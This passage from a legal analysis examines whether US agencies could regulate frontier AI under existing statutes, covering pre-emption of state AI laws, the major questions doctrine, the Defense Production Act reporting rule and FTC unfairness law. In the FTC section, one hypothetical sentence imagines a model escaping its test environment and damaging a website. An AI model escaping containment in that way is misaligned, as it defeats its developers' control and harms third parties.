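Their main argument was pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can override state law expressly, or it can give an agency the power to do so through regulation. The FCC tried to use such a power in its 2018 order, which barred state net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the ban because an agency cannot override state rules in an area where it has no authority to regulate. When the FCC moved broadband to Title I, it gave up its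 authority to impose net neutrality and therefore its power to stop states from doing so. The court left providers free to argue later that a particular state law conflicted with federal law.

The providers made that argument against California and lost. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a federal agency's decision not to regulate did not conflict with the state's law, because the agency no longer had the power to regulate. The Justice Department had already dropped its own suit after President Biden took office, and the trade associations dropped theirs a few months after the ruling. In 2024 another appeals court upheld a New York law that requires providers to offer low-income households a cheap broadband plan, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

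Judge Williams, who dissented from this part of *Mozilla*, thought the result defeated the purpose of Title I. He reasoned that if the FCC may choose light regulation for the whole country, it must be able to protect that choice from state legislatures. The Eighth Circuit had already accepted a version of this view in a 2018 case about internet telephone calls, holding that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services alone. Justice Thomas later questioned whether a mere policy of non-regulation can displace state law. His doubt is hard to answer, because the Constitution makes federal laws supreme and a policy preference found in no statute is not a federal law.

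The Sixth Circuit's decision therefore helped providers less than it seemed to. State net neutrality laws stayed in effect (Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*), and a future FCC will struggle to override them unless it can regain Title II authority. AI developers could face the same outcome. If a company convinced a court that the Commerce Department had no power over model releases, it would defeat the example rule, but it would also show that the department could not override state testing laws. If the example rule were valid, the department might be able to replace conflicting state requirements with a single national one.

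### The 2025 order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that set several agencies to work against state AI laws he considered excessive. A President cannot cancel a state law by order, so everything depended on what powers the agencies had:

- The Justice Department was to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
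- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It was also to make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme.
- Within 90 days of that list, the FCC was to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

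The FCC has the weakest claim. Carr had already asked the public about state AI laws in September 2025 and pointed to two provisions of the Communications Act. Section 253 lets the FCC override state laws that stop companies from providing a telecommunications service, and section 332 limits state control of mobile services. An analyst at the research firm New Street found no state AI law that did either of the things these sections forbid (Communications Daily, 2025). The Supreme Court also read section 253 narrowly in 2004, when it held that the words "any entity" did not protect city-owned networks from state restrictions.

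The net neutrality litigation made it harder for Carr to preempt state AI laws. Since broadband is now an information service, he cannot easily argue that a state AI law that slows the growth of broadband obstructs a telecommunications service. A critic quoted in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) calls AI "one step further removed". Spiwak would like a single national regime for AI but thinks it highly unlikely that the FCC could impose one under the current Communications Act. He also warns that stretching the Act could greatly expand the FCC's powers. If the FCC could use the Act to override California's AI laws, it would have a good argument that it could also regulate AI companies itself.

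The FTC at least has a statute that covers AI companies. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. The draft treats Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme (FTC, 2026). The theory is that such a law pushes companies to distort their models' answers, and that selling distorted answers as accurate deceives customers. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, argues that the Colorado law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require untrue outputs. Even an untrue output need not deceive anyone if the company explains what it is doing. He found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to override a state's civil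 rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement is only guidance, so the FTC would have to convince a judge that its reading of the statute was the best one.

Bullock expects the threat of losing grant money to influence states more than either legal theory. The broadband programme's "non-deployment" funds, meant for uses other than building networks, may exceed $21 billion. States could argue that Congress never allowed the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money over AI policy. But Congress exempted decisions under this programme from the APA and told courts to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, so a state would need to show that its claim fell outside those limits. A poorer state might drop an AI bill rather than spend years in court.

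The agencies have moved slowly. The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department missed its March deadline and had not published its list by late June. Andy Jung, a lawyer writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), said this left the FCC "in limbo". Carr had promised to open a proceeding, saying he was "open-minded" about where it would lead (FedScoop). By 29 November the FTC's statement was still a proposal (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

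The task force has come closest to a result in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's law on 9 April 2026, largely on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win. But Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any judge had ruled on the merits, so the idea that a federal agency can override a state AI law remains untested.

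Other states have continued to pursue AI rules. In June 2026 the governor of Illinois was deciding whether to sign a bill that would require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own safety policies (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). California and New York had already passed laws requiring such developers to have plans for preventing catastrophes.

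## The major questions doctrine and the lesson of the Clean Power Plan

The FCC lost the 2025 net neutrality case because the judges thought another reading of the statute was better. A developer suing over the example rule might win even if the Commerce Department's reading seemed more natural. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear congressional authorization to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The developer would argue that power over the release of AI models is too important for Congress to have granted in general words.

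The Supreme Court had used the reasoning behind the major questions doctrine since at least 1980, but no majority opinion named it until *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). In that opinion, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that in extraordinary cases an agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" for its action (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022).

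The major questions doctrine works in the opposite direction to Chevron deference. Unclear wording in a statute favored the agency under Chevron and has favored neither side since *Loper Bright*. If the court finds a major question, unclear wording counts against the agency.

The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can constitutionally give an agency, and it requires Congress to supply at least an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. In a major questions case, the court assumes Congress could have granted the power and asks whether it did. Congress can therefore respond to a major questions ruling by passing a statute that clearly grants the same power. It used similarly clear language in 2020, when it ordered the EPA to phase down a class of refrigerants that warm the climate.

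### A rule that never took effect

*West Virginia* concerned Section 111 of the 1970 Clean Air Act. Under that section the EPA identifies the "best system of emission reduction" already shown to work, calculates how much a plant using it would emit, and sets a limit at that level. The section applies mainly to new plants, but it also lets the EPA regulate pollution from existing plants that the Act's other programmes leave out. By 2015 the EPA had used this power for only four pollutants. It had based one limit, for example, on filters for acid mist at sulphuric acid plants, and another on flares that burn off gas at landfills.

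In October 2015, under President Obama, the EPA published the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing coal and gas plants. Its "best system" had three parts:

- Coal plants would burn coal more efficiently.
- Gas plants would generate more of the country's electricity, and coal plants less.
- New wind and solar power would replace some of the output of both.

The EPA expected only small cuts from making coal plants more efficient, since they were already running near peak efficiency, so most of the cuts had to come from moving production to cleaner plants. It projected that coal's share of electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. No existing coal plant could have met the resulting limits just by running more cleanly. Owners would have had to produce less, invest in cleaner generation elsewhere or buy credits from plants that emitted less than their limits.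 The plan aimed to bring the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions 32% below their 2005 level by 2030.

Dozens of challengers, including 27 states, sued on the day the EPA issued the plan. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 9 February 2016 by five votes to four. The Court had never before halted a federal regulation that no lower court had yet reviewed. After President Trump took office in 2017, the D.C. Circuit paused the case at the government's request. In 2019 the EPA concluded that the plan exceeded the agency's power, repealed it, and issued a replacement that called only for improvements at individual plants. On 19 January 2021, a day before President Biden's inauguration, the D.C. Circuit struck down both the repeal and the replacement because it thought the Act allowed shifts between plants.

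That decision formally revived the Clean Power Plan, though the new administration did not want to enforce it and planned to write another rule. States and coal companies appealed to the Supreme Court anyway. The administration argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Court decided the case because the government had not promised to avoid similar limits in future.

### The signs of a major question

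The Court ruled against the EPA by six votes to three on 30 June 2022. Roberts's opinion relied on several features of the plan that made a major question likely:

- The economic and political stakes were very high. The EPA itself expected billions of dollars in compliance costs and the closure of dozens of coal plants. Another federal agency projected that the plan would reduce GDP by at least a trillion dollars by 2040.
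- The EPA had found a new power in an old statute. It had seldom used this part of Section 111, and had never used it to move production from one kind of plant to another.
- The plan changed the agency's role. The EPA had previously made each plant run more cleanly, but now it would decide how much of the nation's electricity should come from coal. It had admitted that running the grid was outside its traditional expertise.
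- Congress had declined to pass the same policy. It had several times considered and rejected a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit.

After deciding that the case raised a major question, the Court looked for clear authorization and found none. Roberts thought that the word "system", without context, was too vague to support such a large power. He did not decide whether Section 111 covers only measures at individual plants.

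The government had argued that the EPA's power was limited because the agency could not require a shift that was exorbitantly expensive or endangered the electricity supply. Roberts replied that this showed how broad the power was, since the EPA alone would weigh the main considerations of national energy policy. An agency therefore gains little by using a legally doubtful power with restraint, because the court considers what the agency could do next under the same reading of the statute.

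Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, dissented. She argued that Congress often chooses broad words because it knows it cannot foresee every problem, and that judges should apply those words as written. *West Virginia v. EPA*, a Cato Institute essay on the case, agrees that the Court should be wary when agencies claim new powers under old statutes, but criticizes Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance. He did not say how many signs a challenger must show or how large the stakes must be.

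The power industry had already met the plan's national goal when the Court ruled in 2022. By 2019 its carbon dioxide emissions were about a third below the 2005 level, eleven years ahead of schedule, mainly because cheap gas and growing wind and solar output had displaced coal. Kagan noted in her dissent that market forces had produced the shift the plan was meant to require. Forecasts in 2015 of plant closures and higher electricity prices had helped make the plan look momentous, but by 2022 it would have required little that companies were not already doing.

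Something similar could happen with AI. Large developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, and six companies have promised to hire safety auditors, so the example rule might change their behaviour only slightly. *West Virginia* suggests that this small effect would not protect the rule in court. The power industry's success also does not show that AI companies would reach the rule's goal by themselves. Utilities gave up coal because gas was cheaper, whereas a developer whose model failed a safety test would usually earn more by releasing it.

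### Cases on both sides of the line

The Court had used the same reasoning against two pandemic measures in the year before *West Virginia*, and it used it again in 2023. Government lawyers can cite two cases decided in the government's favor.

| Case | Power the agency claimed | Statutory words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (2007) | EPA power over emissions from new cars | "air pollutant" | Agency has the power |
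| Evictions (2021) | A national ban on many evictions during the pandemic | rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Blocked |
| Vaccine-or-test rule (2022) | Vaccination or regular testing at large employers, covering 84 million people | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Blocked |
| Health workers (2022) | Vaccination of staff at health facilities | a general power to set safety requirements | Allowed |
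| Student loans (2023) | Cancelling $430 billion of debt | power to "waive or modify" loan provisions | Struck down |

The two vaccine decisions came on the same day. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which issued the vaccine-or-test rule, protects people from hazards at work and had never adopted such a broad public health measure in half a century. The Department of Health and Human Services had long required health facilities to take precautions against infection, and many states already required health workers to be vaccinated. The department won although the statute did not mention vaccines and the federal government had not traditionally imposed such a requirement itself.

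In the greenhouse gas case, *Massachusetts v. EPA*, several states wanted the agency to limit emissions from new cars. The EPA, then under President George W. Bush, replied that Congress could not have meant to give it authority over something as important as the climate. It relied on a 2000 decision in which the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco. The Court rejected the comparison by five votes to four, because the Clean Air Act defined "air pollutant" very broadly and the EPA would be limiting emissions from cars, as it already did for other gases.

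*Massachusetts* and *West Virginia* are hard to reconcile in how they treat congressional inaction. In *Massachusetts* (2007), the Court thought that later Congresses' failure to limit greenhouse gases was not evidence of what an earlier Congress had meant, but in *West Virginia* (2022) it counted similar failures against the EPA. The Court had also narrowed the effect of *Massachusetts* in 2014, when it refused to let the EPA use the words "air pollutant" to demand permits for greenhouse gases from millions of small sources, including offices, schools and churches.

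### The tariff case

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. He set a tariff of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and the total on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

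The Court held, six votes to three, that the 1977 Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority observed that many statutes let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. Laws that do allow the President to set tariffs use words such as "duty" and often cap the rate or duration.

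Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | View of the doctrine | Were the tariffs lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | It applied, and Congress had not clearly authorised tariffs | No |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gave the same answer | No |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | It does not cover foreign affairs, and the Act was clear enough anyway | Yes |

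Roberts saw the same signs as in earlier major questions cases. No President had used the 1977 Act to impose a tariff in its half century. The government also predicted that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, far more than the sums in those cases. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws, which the government had already sought in the student loan case. An agency could not escape the doctrine just by calling AI an urgent danger.

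#### A special rule or ordinary reading

Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's opinion in full but disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that protects the lawmaking power the Constitution gives to Congress. Under this rule, a court rejects a claim to an extraordinary power unless the statute grants it clearly, even if the statute's words could easily cover it. He argued that a mistaken ruling for the executive is hard to undo, because Congress needs the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, to take the power back.

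Gorsuch also answered Kagan's earlier charge that the Court had invented the doctrine. He traced the idea to English cases, including one from 1786 about the Company of Cutlers, which regulated knife-makers under an Act of Parliament. The company had seized forks it thought were badly made, and the judges held that Parliament had to grant such an unusual power expressly.

Barrett regards the doctrine as part of the ordinary reading of statutes. A reasonable reader knows that Congress usually makes the big decisions itself, and so expects it to be clear when it delegates one. In an earlier case she had compared an agency to a babysitter who is given a credit card and told to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, most people would think she has gone too far. Gorsuch replied that a trip to an amusement park plainly is fun. In his view,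 people object because the babysitter is acting for the parents and needs clear permission for anything extraordinary, which is his own version of the doctrine.

The difference matters when the natural meaning of a statute covers a power that the statute does not mention. Gorsuch's best example is the tobacco case. Congress had defined a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine fits that description, yet the FDA lost. His account of that case is stronger than Barrett's, since ordinary reading alone would have favoured the agency. Barrett is more persuasive on what judges should do. She argued that if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power, a court has no good reason to reject the most natural reading of the grant.

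Kagan thinks judges need only the statute's words, its context and some common sense about how Congress delegates. Gorsuch suggested that she had come close to adopting the doctrine, but she denied being a convert. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, calls the doctrine a "thumb on the scale" against the executive, so, counting Gorsuch, at least four justices see it as more than ordinary reading. Three reject it. Roberts and Barrett therefore have the deciding votes whenever an agency has the more natural reading but no specific authorization. Roberts's opinion cites both constitutional structure and common sense, and does not choose between the two accounts.

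#### Foreign affairs and the President

In dissent, Kavanaugh argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He said that Congress often writes foreign policy statutes broadly to give the President room to negotiate and respond to threats, and that the Court had never applied the doctrine to such a statute. In his view, tariffs are part of foreign affairs because Presidents use them to bargain. He cited tariffs on India that President Trump reduced after India agreed, according to the government, to stop importing Russian oil.

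Gorsuch would accept a much smaller exception than Kavanaugh. He thinks the doctrine may have less force when a statute overlaps with a power that the Constitution gives the President directly, such as command of the armed forces. As the government conceded, only Congress has the power to set tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch also warned that Kavanaugh's exception could leave little of the doctrine, since climate change and the pandemic were both global problems. Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs but left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

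The answer matters for AI because much federal action against AI companies in 2026 has relied on export controls and other national-security powers. Three justices would probably exempt an order that keeps a model out of foreign hands from the doctrine, and Gorsuch might too if the order drew on the President's own powers. The example rule would be harder to defend on this ground because it governs releases inside the United States, including those by American companies to American customers.

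### The EPA turns the doctrine against itself

Agencies can also use the doctrine to give up a power. The EPA did so in 2019, citing major questions as a reason to repeal the Clean Power Plan, and again on a larger scale in 2026. In 2009, after *Massachusetts*, the agency had formally concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the EPA to regulate emissions from new vehicles and became the basis for most federal climate rules.

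On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump told the EPA to review the finding. The agency published a proposal to withdraw it that August and received more than 570,000 public comments, according to Davis Polk. On 12 February 2026, the EPA announced that it was withdrawing the finding and repealing its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Similar findings support its rules for power plants and for oil and gas facilities, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects the agency to withdraw those too.

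The EPA now reads the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles as covering only pollution with local or regional effects. It also argues that Congress has not clearly given it a power as large as climate regulation, and that limits on American vehicles would be futile because they would hardly affect the climate. *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, describes the EPA's case as primarily legal. The agency had proposed a separate argument based on climate science but dropped it. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) argues that the repeal of the endangerment finding still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter.

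*Massachusetts* is the main obstacle for the EPA because it held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. Akin's *EPA's Rescission of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up a High‑Stakes Legal Fight* adds that the 2007 decision barred the agency from using policy reasons to avoid deciding whether the gases endanger people, and that the futility argument may be such a reason. But the Supreme Court could overrule or narrow the decision. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, an essay from Georgetown's law school, notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

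The withdrawal took effect on 20 April 2026, and states, health groups and environmental organisations are challenging it in the D.C. Circuit. According to Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the withdrawal, the court set deadlines for preliminary motions in April but none for the main arguments (Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In July about twenty states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case (Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). They say that the EPA replaced the analysis behind its futility argument with one that the public had no chance to examine. In mid-August the court still had no schedule for the main arguments. Menton suspects that the challengers hope to delay a decision until a new President takes office in 2029. That is speculation, though the Clean Power Plan case did outlast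 two administrations.

An agency that opposes a rule has good reason to argue that it lacks the power to issue it. A later administration can reverse a change of policy, but a court ruling that the agency lacks the power is much harder to undo, as the net neutrality litigation showed. An administration that disliked the example rule could therefore repeal it on the ground that the Commerce Department's statute never covered AI models.

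This strategy has its own risk. The D.C. Circuit overturned the 2019 repeal of the Clean Power Plan because the EPA had misread the Clean Air Act. An agency that justifies a repeal only by claiming it lacks the power to regulate has no other justification if a court finds that it has that power.

### Would AI testing be a major question?

Suppose the Commerce Department based the example rule on an imaginary 1970 statute that lets it "set safety standards for products sold in interstate commerce". Those words could plausibly cover an AI model, so the department would have a reasonable chance of winning under *Loper Bright*. A developer would then argue that the rule raises a major question and that Congress has not clearly authorised it.

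**Economic and political weight.** The department would stress that the rule covers very few companies. If ten developers each released three covered models a year and every test cost $2 million, the direct cost would be $60 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the $430 billion in the student loan case. The developers would also count the delay. If testing delayed the release of a product that earns $500 million a month by two months, it would postpone $1 billion in sales for a single company.

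The developers would probably win on this point even without those figures. If the statute covers models above 10^26 operations, the same words would let the department test much smaller ones, or set a standard that no model could pass. Roberts made a similar point about the EPA, which could have required a small shift away from coal or a large one. The developers could also easily show the issue's political weight by citing the bills in Congress, the state laws and the President's orders on the subject.

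Federal agencies have not required developers to pass tests before releasing general-purpose AI models, so challengers to such a rule would argue that the agency was claiming a new power in an old statute. They would also cite the clause against mandatory licensing in the June 2026 executive order. An older statute could still grant the power despite that clause, but in the tobacco case the FDA's repeated statements that it could not regulate tobacco counted against the agency.

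The department's best answer is that it is applying an existing power to a new technology. The words "air pollutant" cover carbon dioxide whether or not Congress foresaw limits on it. This answer would be much stronger if the department had regularly used the 1970 statute to test other dangerous products before sale. If it had written only labelling standards, the rule would resemble the EPA's shift from requiring cleaner plants to requiring a different mix of plants.

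The Commerce Department has more expertise in AI than the EPA had in running the electricity grid, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. But the department mostly promotes business and sets voluntary standards, and deciding which models the public may use would make it a gatekeeper for an industry.

A 2014 D.C. Circuit case, *Loving v. IRS*, shows how judges may react. The Internal Revenue Service had tried to make hundreds of thousands of paid tax preparers pass an exam, relying on an 1884 statute about people who represent taxpayers before the Treasury. Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion rejecting the scheme, partly because the agency had never claimed such a power over that industry. The example rule would cover fewer companies, but it too would require them to pass a test before they could do business.

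A challenger would ask why Congress was debating bills to create a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department if the department already had the power to regulate AI. The department could reply that a pending bill has not been rejected, and that legislators may want to replace an uncertain power with a clear one. It could also cite the view in *Massachusetts* that later inaction by Congress is weak evidence of what an earlier law means. Each failed bill would weaken the department's reply, so supporters of AI legislation who lose a vote may also damage the case for using existing statutes.

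Kavanaugh also looks at whether the agency relies on an obscure provision, since Congress seldom hides a large power in a minor clause. A statute mainly about product safety would do well on this test, unlike a phrase in a law about, say, collecting trade statistics. Gorsuch would ask for more, because he thinks that broad words, even in an important statute, can be too general to grant an extraordinary power.

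The developers seem more likely to win if the statute is as general as this one. The six justices who accept the doctrine disagreed in the tariff case about foreign affairs and about how clear the 1977 Act was, but a domestic testing rule would not raise the foreign affairs question. Barrett might accept less explicit wording than Gorsuch would. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would not require the statute to be especially clear. The department would still need Roberts and Barrett, who both voted against the government in *West Virginia* and the student loan case.

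The department could improve its odds in court with a narrower rule. Requiring developers only to report their training runs and test results would give the government useful information without restricting who may sell a model, and developers would have a harder time arguing that such a rule transforms the industry. The government could also look for a statute under which an agency already tests a particular kind of product before sale, such as medical devices, and apply it to AI models in that field. That rule would be closer to the vaccine requirement for health workers, which the Court allowed, than to the one for 84 million people, which it blocked. But it would leave general-purpose models, the main target of the example rule, largely untouched.

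## Using existing consumer-protection and production statutes to regulate AI

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that required developers to report on their models but left them free to release them. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its 1938 ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Apart from export-control law, these are the two older statutes that agencies have used most directly against the risks of frontier models. Officials have long said that such statutes cover AI. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues quote Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." She is right, but a law that applies to AI companies may still give an agency very little power over what they release.

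### The reporting rule under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three remaining parts. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, which lets the President demand information from companies.

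Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this last power. It told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft, who owned the finished model, and the results of tests in which staff or outsiders tried to make it do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The department began with a mandatory survey, which the leading developers had answered before the proposed rule appeared, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

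The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that also runs export controls, proposed the rule. It would have made the survey a recurring requirement. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes quarterly notices from every company above the thresholds, and quarterly confirmations from companies with nothing new to report. A developer would have had to tell the government if a model did badly in a safety test, but the rule would not have prevented or delayed the model's release.

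Section 705 lets the President require reports "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. This wording is broad, and since *Loper Bright* courts have treated "appropriate" as a sign that Congress left the choice to the executive. The section also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau had used Section 705 for decades to survey suppliers of military parts and materials, and drafted the AI rule as an amendment to its regulations on those surveys.

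Opponents of the rule had three main arguments about its legal basis:

- **The purpose.** The information has to help administer the Defense Production Act. If the government was not ordering, subsidising or rationing AI models under the Act, it was hard to see what the reports would help it to administer. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that reliable models, safe from cyberattack and misuse, were "imperative for maintaining national defense".
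- **The form.** The older surveys usually asked an industry for a snapshot. Quarterly reports on safety tests, with no end date, look more like supervision.
- **The novelty.** No President had used the Act to watch over the safety of a consumer technology, so a challenger could call this a new power in an old statute.

The argument about purpose is the most serious, because the studies mentioned in section 705 concern industry's capacity to supply the armed forces. How well a chatbot refuses questions about viruses has little to do with that capacity. The government can reasonably answer that the Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model that can break into power grids bears directly on that. Grabow (2026), in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have worked with "an ever-expanding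 definition of national defense". That history helps the government, since Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act while Presidents were using it for vaccines, clean energy and natural gas.

A major questions challenge would also have been weaker against the reporting rule than against the example rule. The Bureau knew of no more than 15 companies above its thresholds, and filling in a form burdens a developer far less than delaying a launch. A court would probably have upheld at least a trimmed version, but no court ever ruled on it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and the Bureau never issued a final rule. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later President could order the same reports again.

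That President would need the Act to be in force. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has lately renewed them for months at a time, first to January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In September President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that runs to 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of that law (2026) included another extension of the Act. Four sections never expire, including one that lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense, but Section 705 is not one of them.

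Title I of the Defense Production Act would not fill the gap. The government could perhaps use it to get priority access to a model and then test it, but that priority would not let the government stop the company from serving other customers. To control the civilian market, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and a model that a company can copy at will is hardly scarce. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would narrow Title I further by allowing its use only in a declared emergency or disaster.

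### What the FTC must prove

The FTC Act reaches far more companies than the Defense Production Act, and it has no expiration date. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC can bring a case over either kind of practice, and each has its own legal test.

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC has lately used this standard against exaggerated claims about what AI products can do. The standard would also fit a developer that promised to test every model for weapons knowledge and then skipped the tests. The developer would argue that the promise did not matter to consumers, who choose a chatbot for its price or writing and have never read the company's safety policy.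 A business that bought the model for its own customer service might care more about the promise.

A bigger weakness of deception law as a safety tool is that a company can avoid liability by promising nothing. A developer that clearly disclosed that its model was untested and might help someone build a bomb would not be deceiving anyone. Under the FTC's draft policy statement of July 2026, false answers that result from the technology's limits raise no problem by themselves, although misleading customers about how often they occur may be unlawful.

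Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the statement would also extend deception from what a company tells its customers to how it designs the model. A company could be breaking the law if it steers answers towards goals its users did not ask for without telling them prominently. This theory could work against safety measures such as training a model to give vague answers about pathogens. That training steers the model away from what the user asked for, so a developer would want to disclose it as well. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that the statement goes beyond section 5 and makes the FTC a judge of which outputs are accurate enough.

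Unfairness needs no broken promise, so it is the more promising ground for safety. Congress defined it in 1994, and each part of the definition gives a developer something to contest:

| What the FTC must show | Where an AI developer would press |
|---|---|
| The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" | Nobody can put a reliable probability on a catastrophe that has not happened, and the victims may not be the company's customers |
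| Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury | Strong for victims of a cyberattack, weak for users who ignored a clear warning |
| Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | A useful model has millions of satisfied users, and the FTC must weigh them against a remote harm |

The FTC has applied the general wording of section 5 to data security, for which it had no specific rule. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 600,000 guests. The FTC sued Wyndham for unfairly careless security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that section 5 covered such failures. A frontier developer that lets a model escape its test environment and damage someone's website is in a similar position, except that the injured party is not its customer.

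After a file with the details of about 9,300 patients leaked from a computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonable" security programme. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do, so a judge could not fairly punish the company for disobeying. An order to make a model "reasonably safe" would fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name particular tests and safeguards, which means it would first need to know which ones work.

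### Cases against one company and rules for all

The FTC can bring a case under section 5 over what one company has already done, or issue a rule that states in advance what every company must do. Breaking a rule can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Courts struck down two recent FTC rules within a year of each other, on different grounds.

In April 2024 the FTC banned almost all non-compete clauses, which stop workers from leaving to join a rival. About 30 million Americans had one. The FTC relied on its power to prevent "unfair methods of competition", a separate phrase in section 5, and on section 6(g), which lets it make rules "for the purpose of carrying out" the Act. Ryan, a tax-services firm from Dallas, sued the same day. On 20 August, two weeks before the ban would have taken effect, Judge Ada Brown set it aside nationwide. In *Ryan v. FTC* she held that section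 6(g) covers only the agency's internal procedures, partly because Congress set no penalty for breaking a rule made under it. She also found the ban arbitrary because the FTC had not justified so broad a ban or properly considered narrower ones.

Whether the FTC had the power to issue the non-compete ban was a closer question than this outcome suggests. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit upheld an FTC rule on octane labels at petrol pumps, reading section 6(g) as a power to make binding rules. A month before Brown's ruling, a Pennsylvania judge thought the ban was probably lawful. A Florida judge blocked it for one company, but for a different reason from Brown's, because he thought it raised a major question that section 6(g) did not clearly answer. The FTC appealed against Brown's decision but, under new leadership, dropped the appeal in September 2025. That week it took action against a single pet-cremation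 company over its non-compete clauses, which it could do without a rule.

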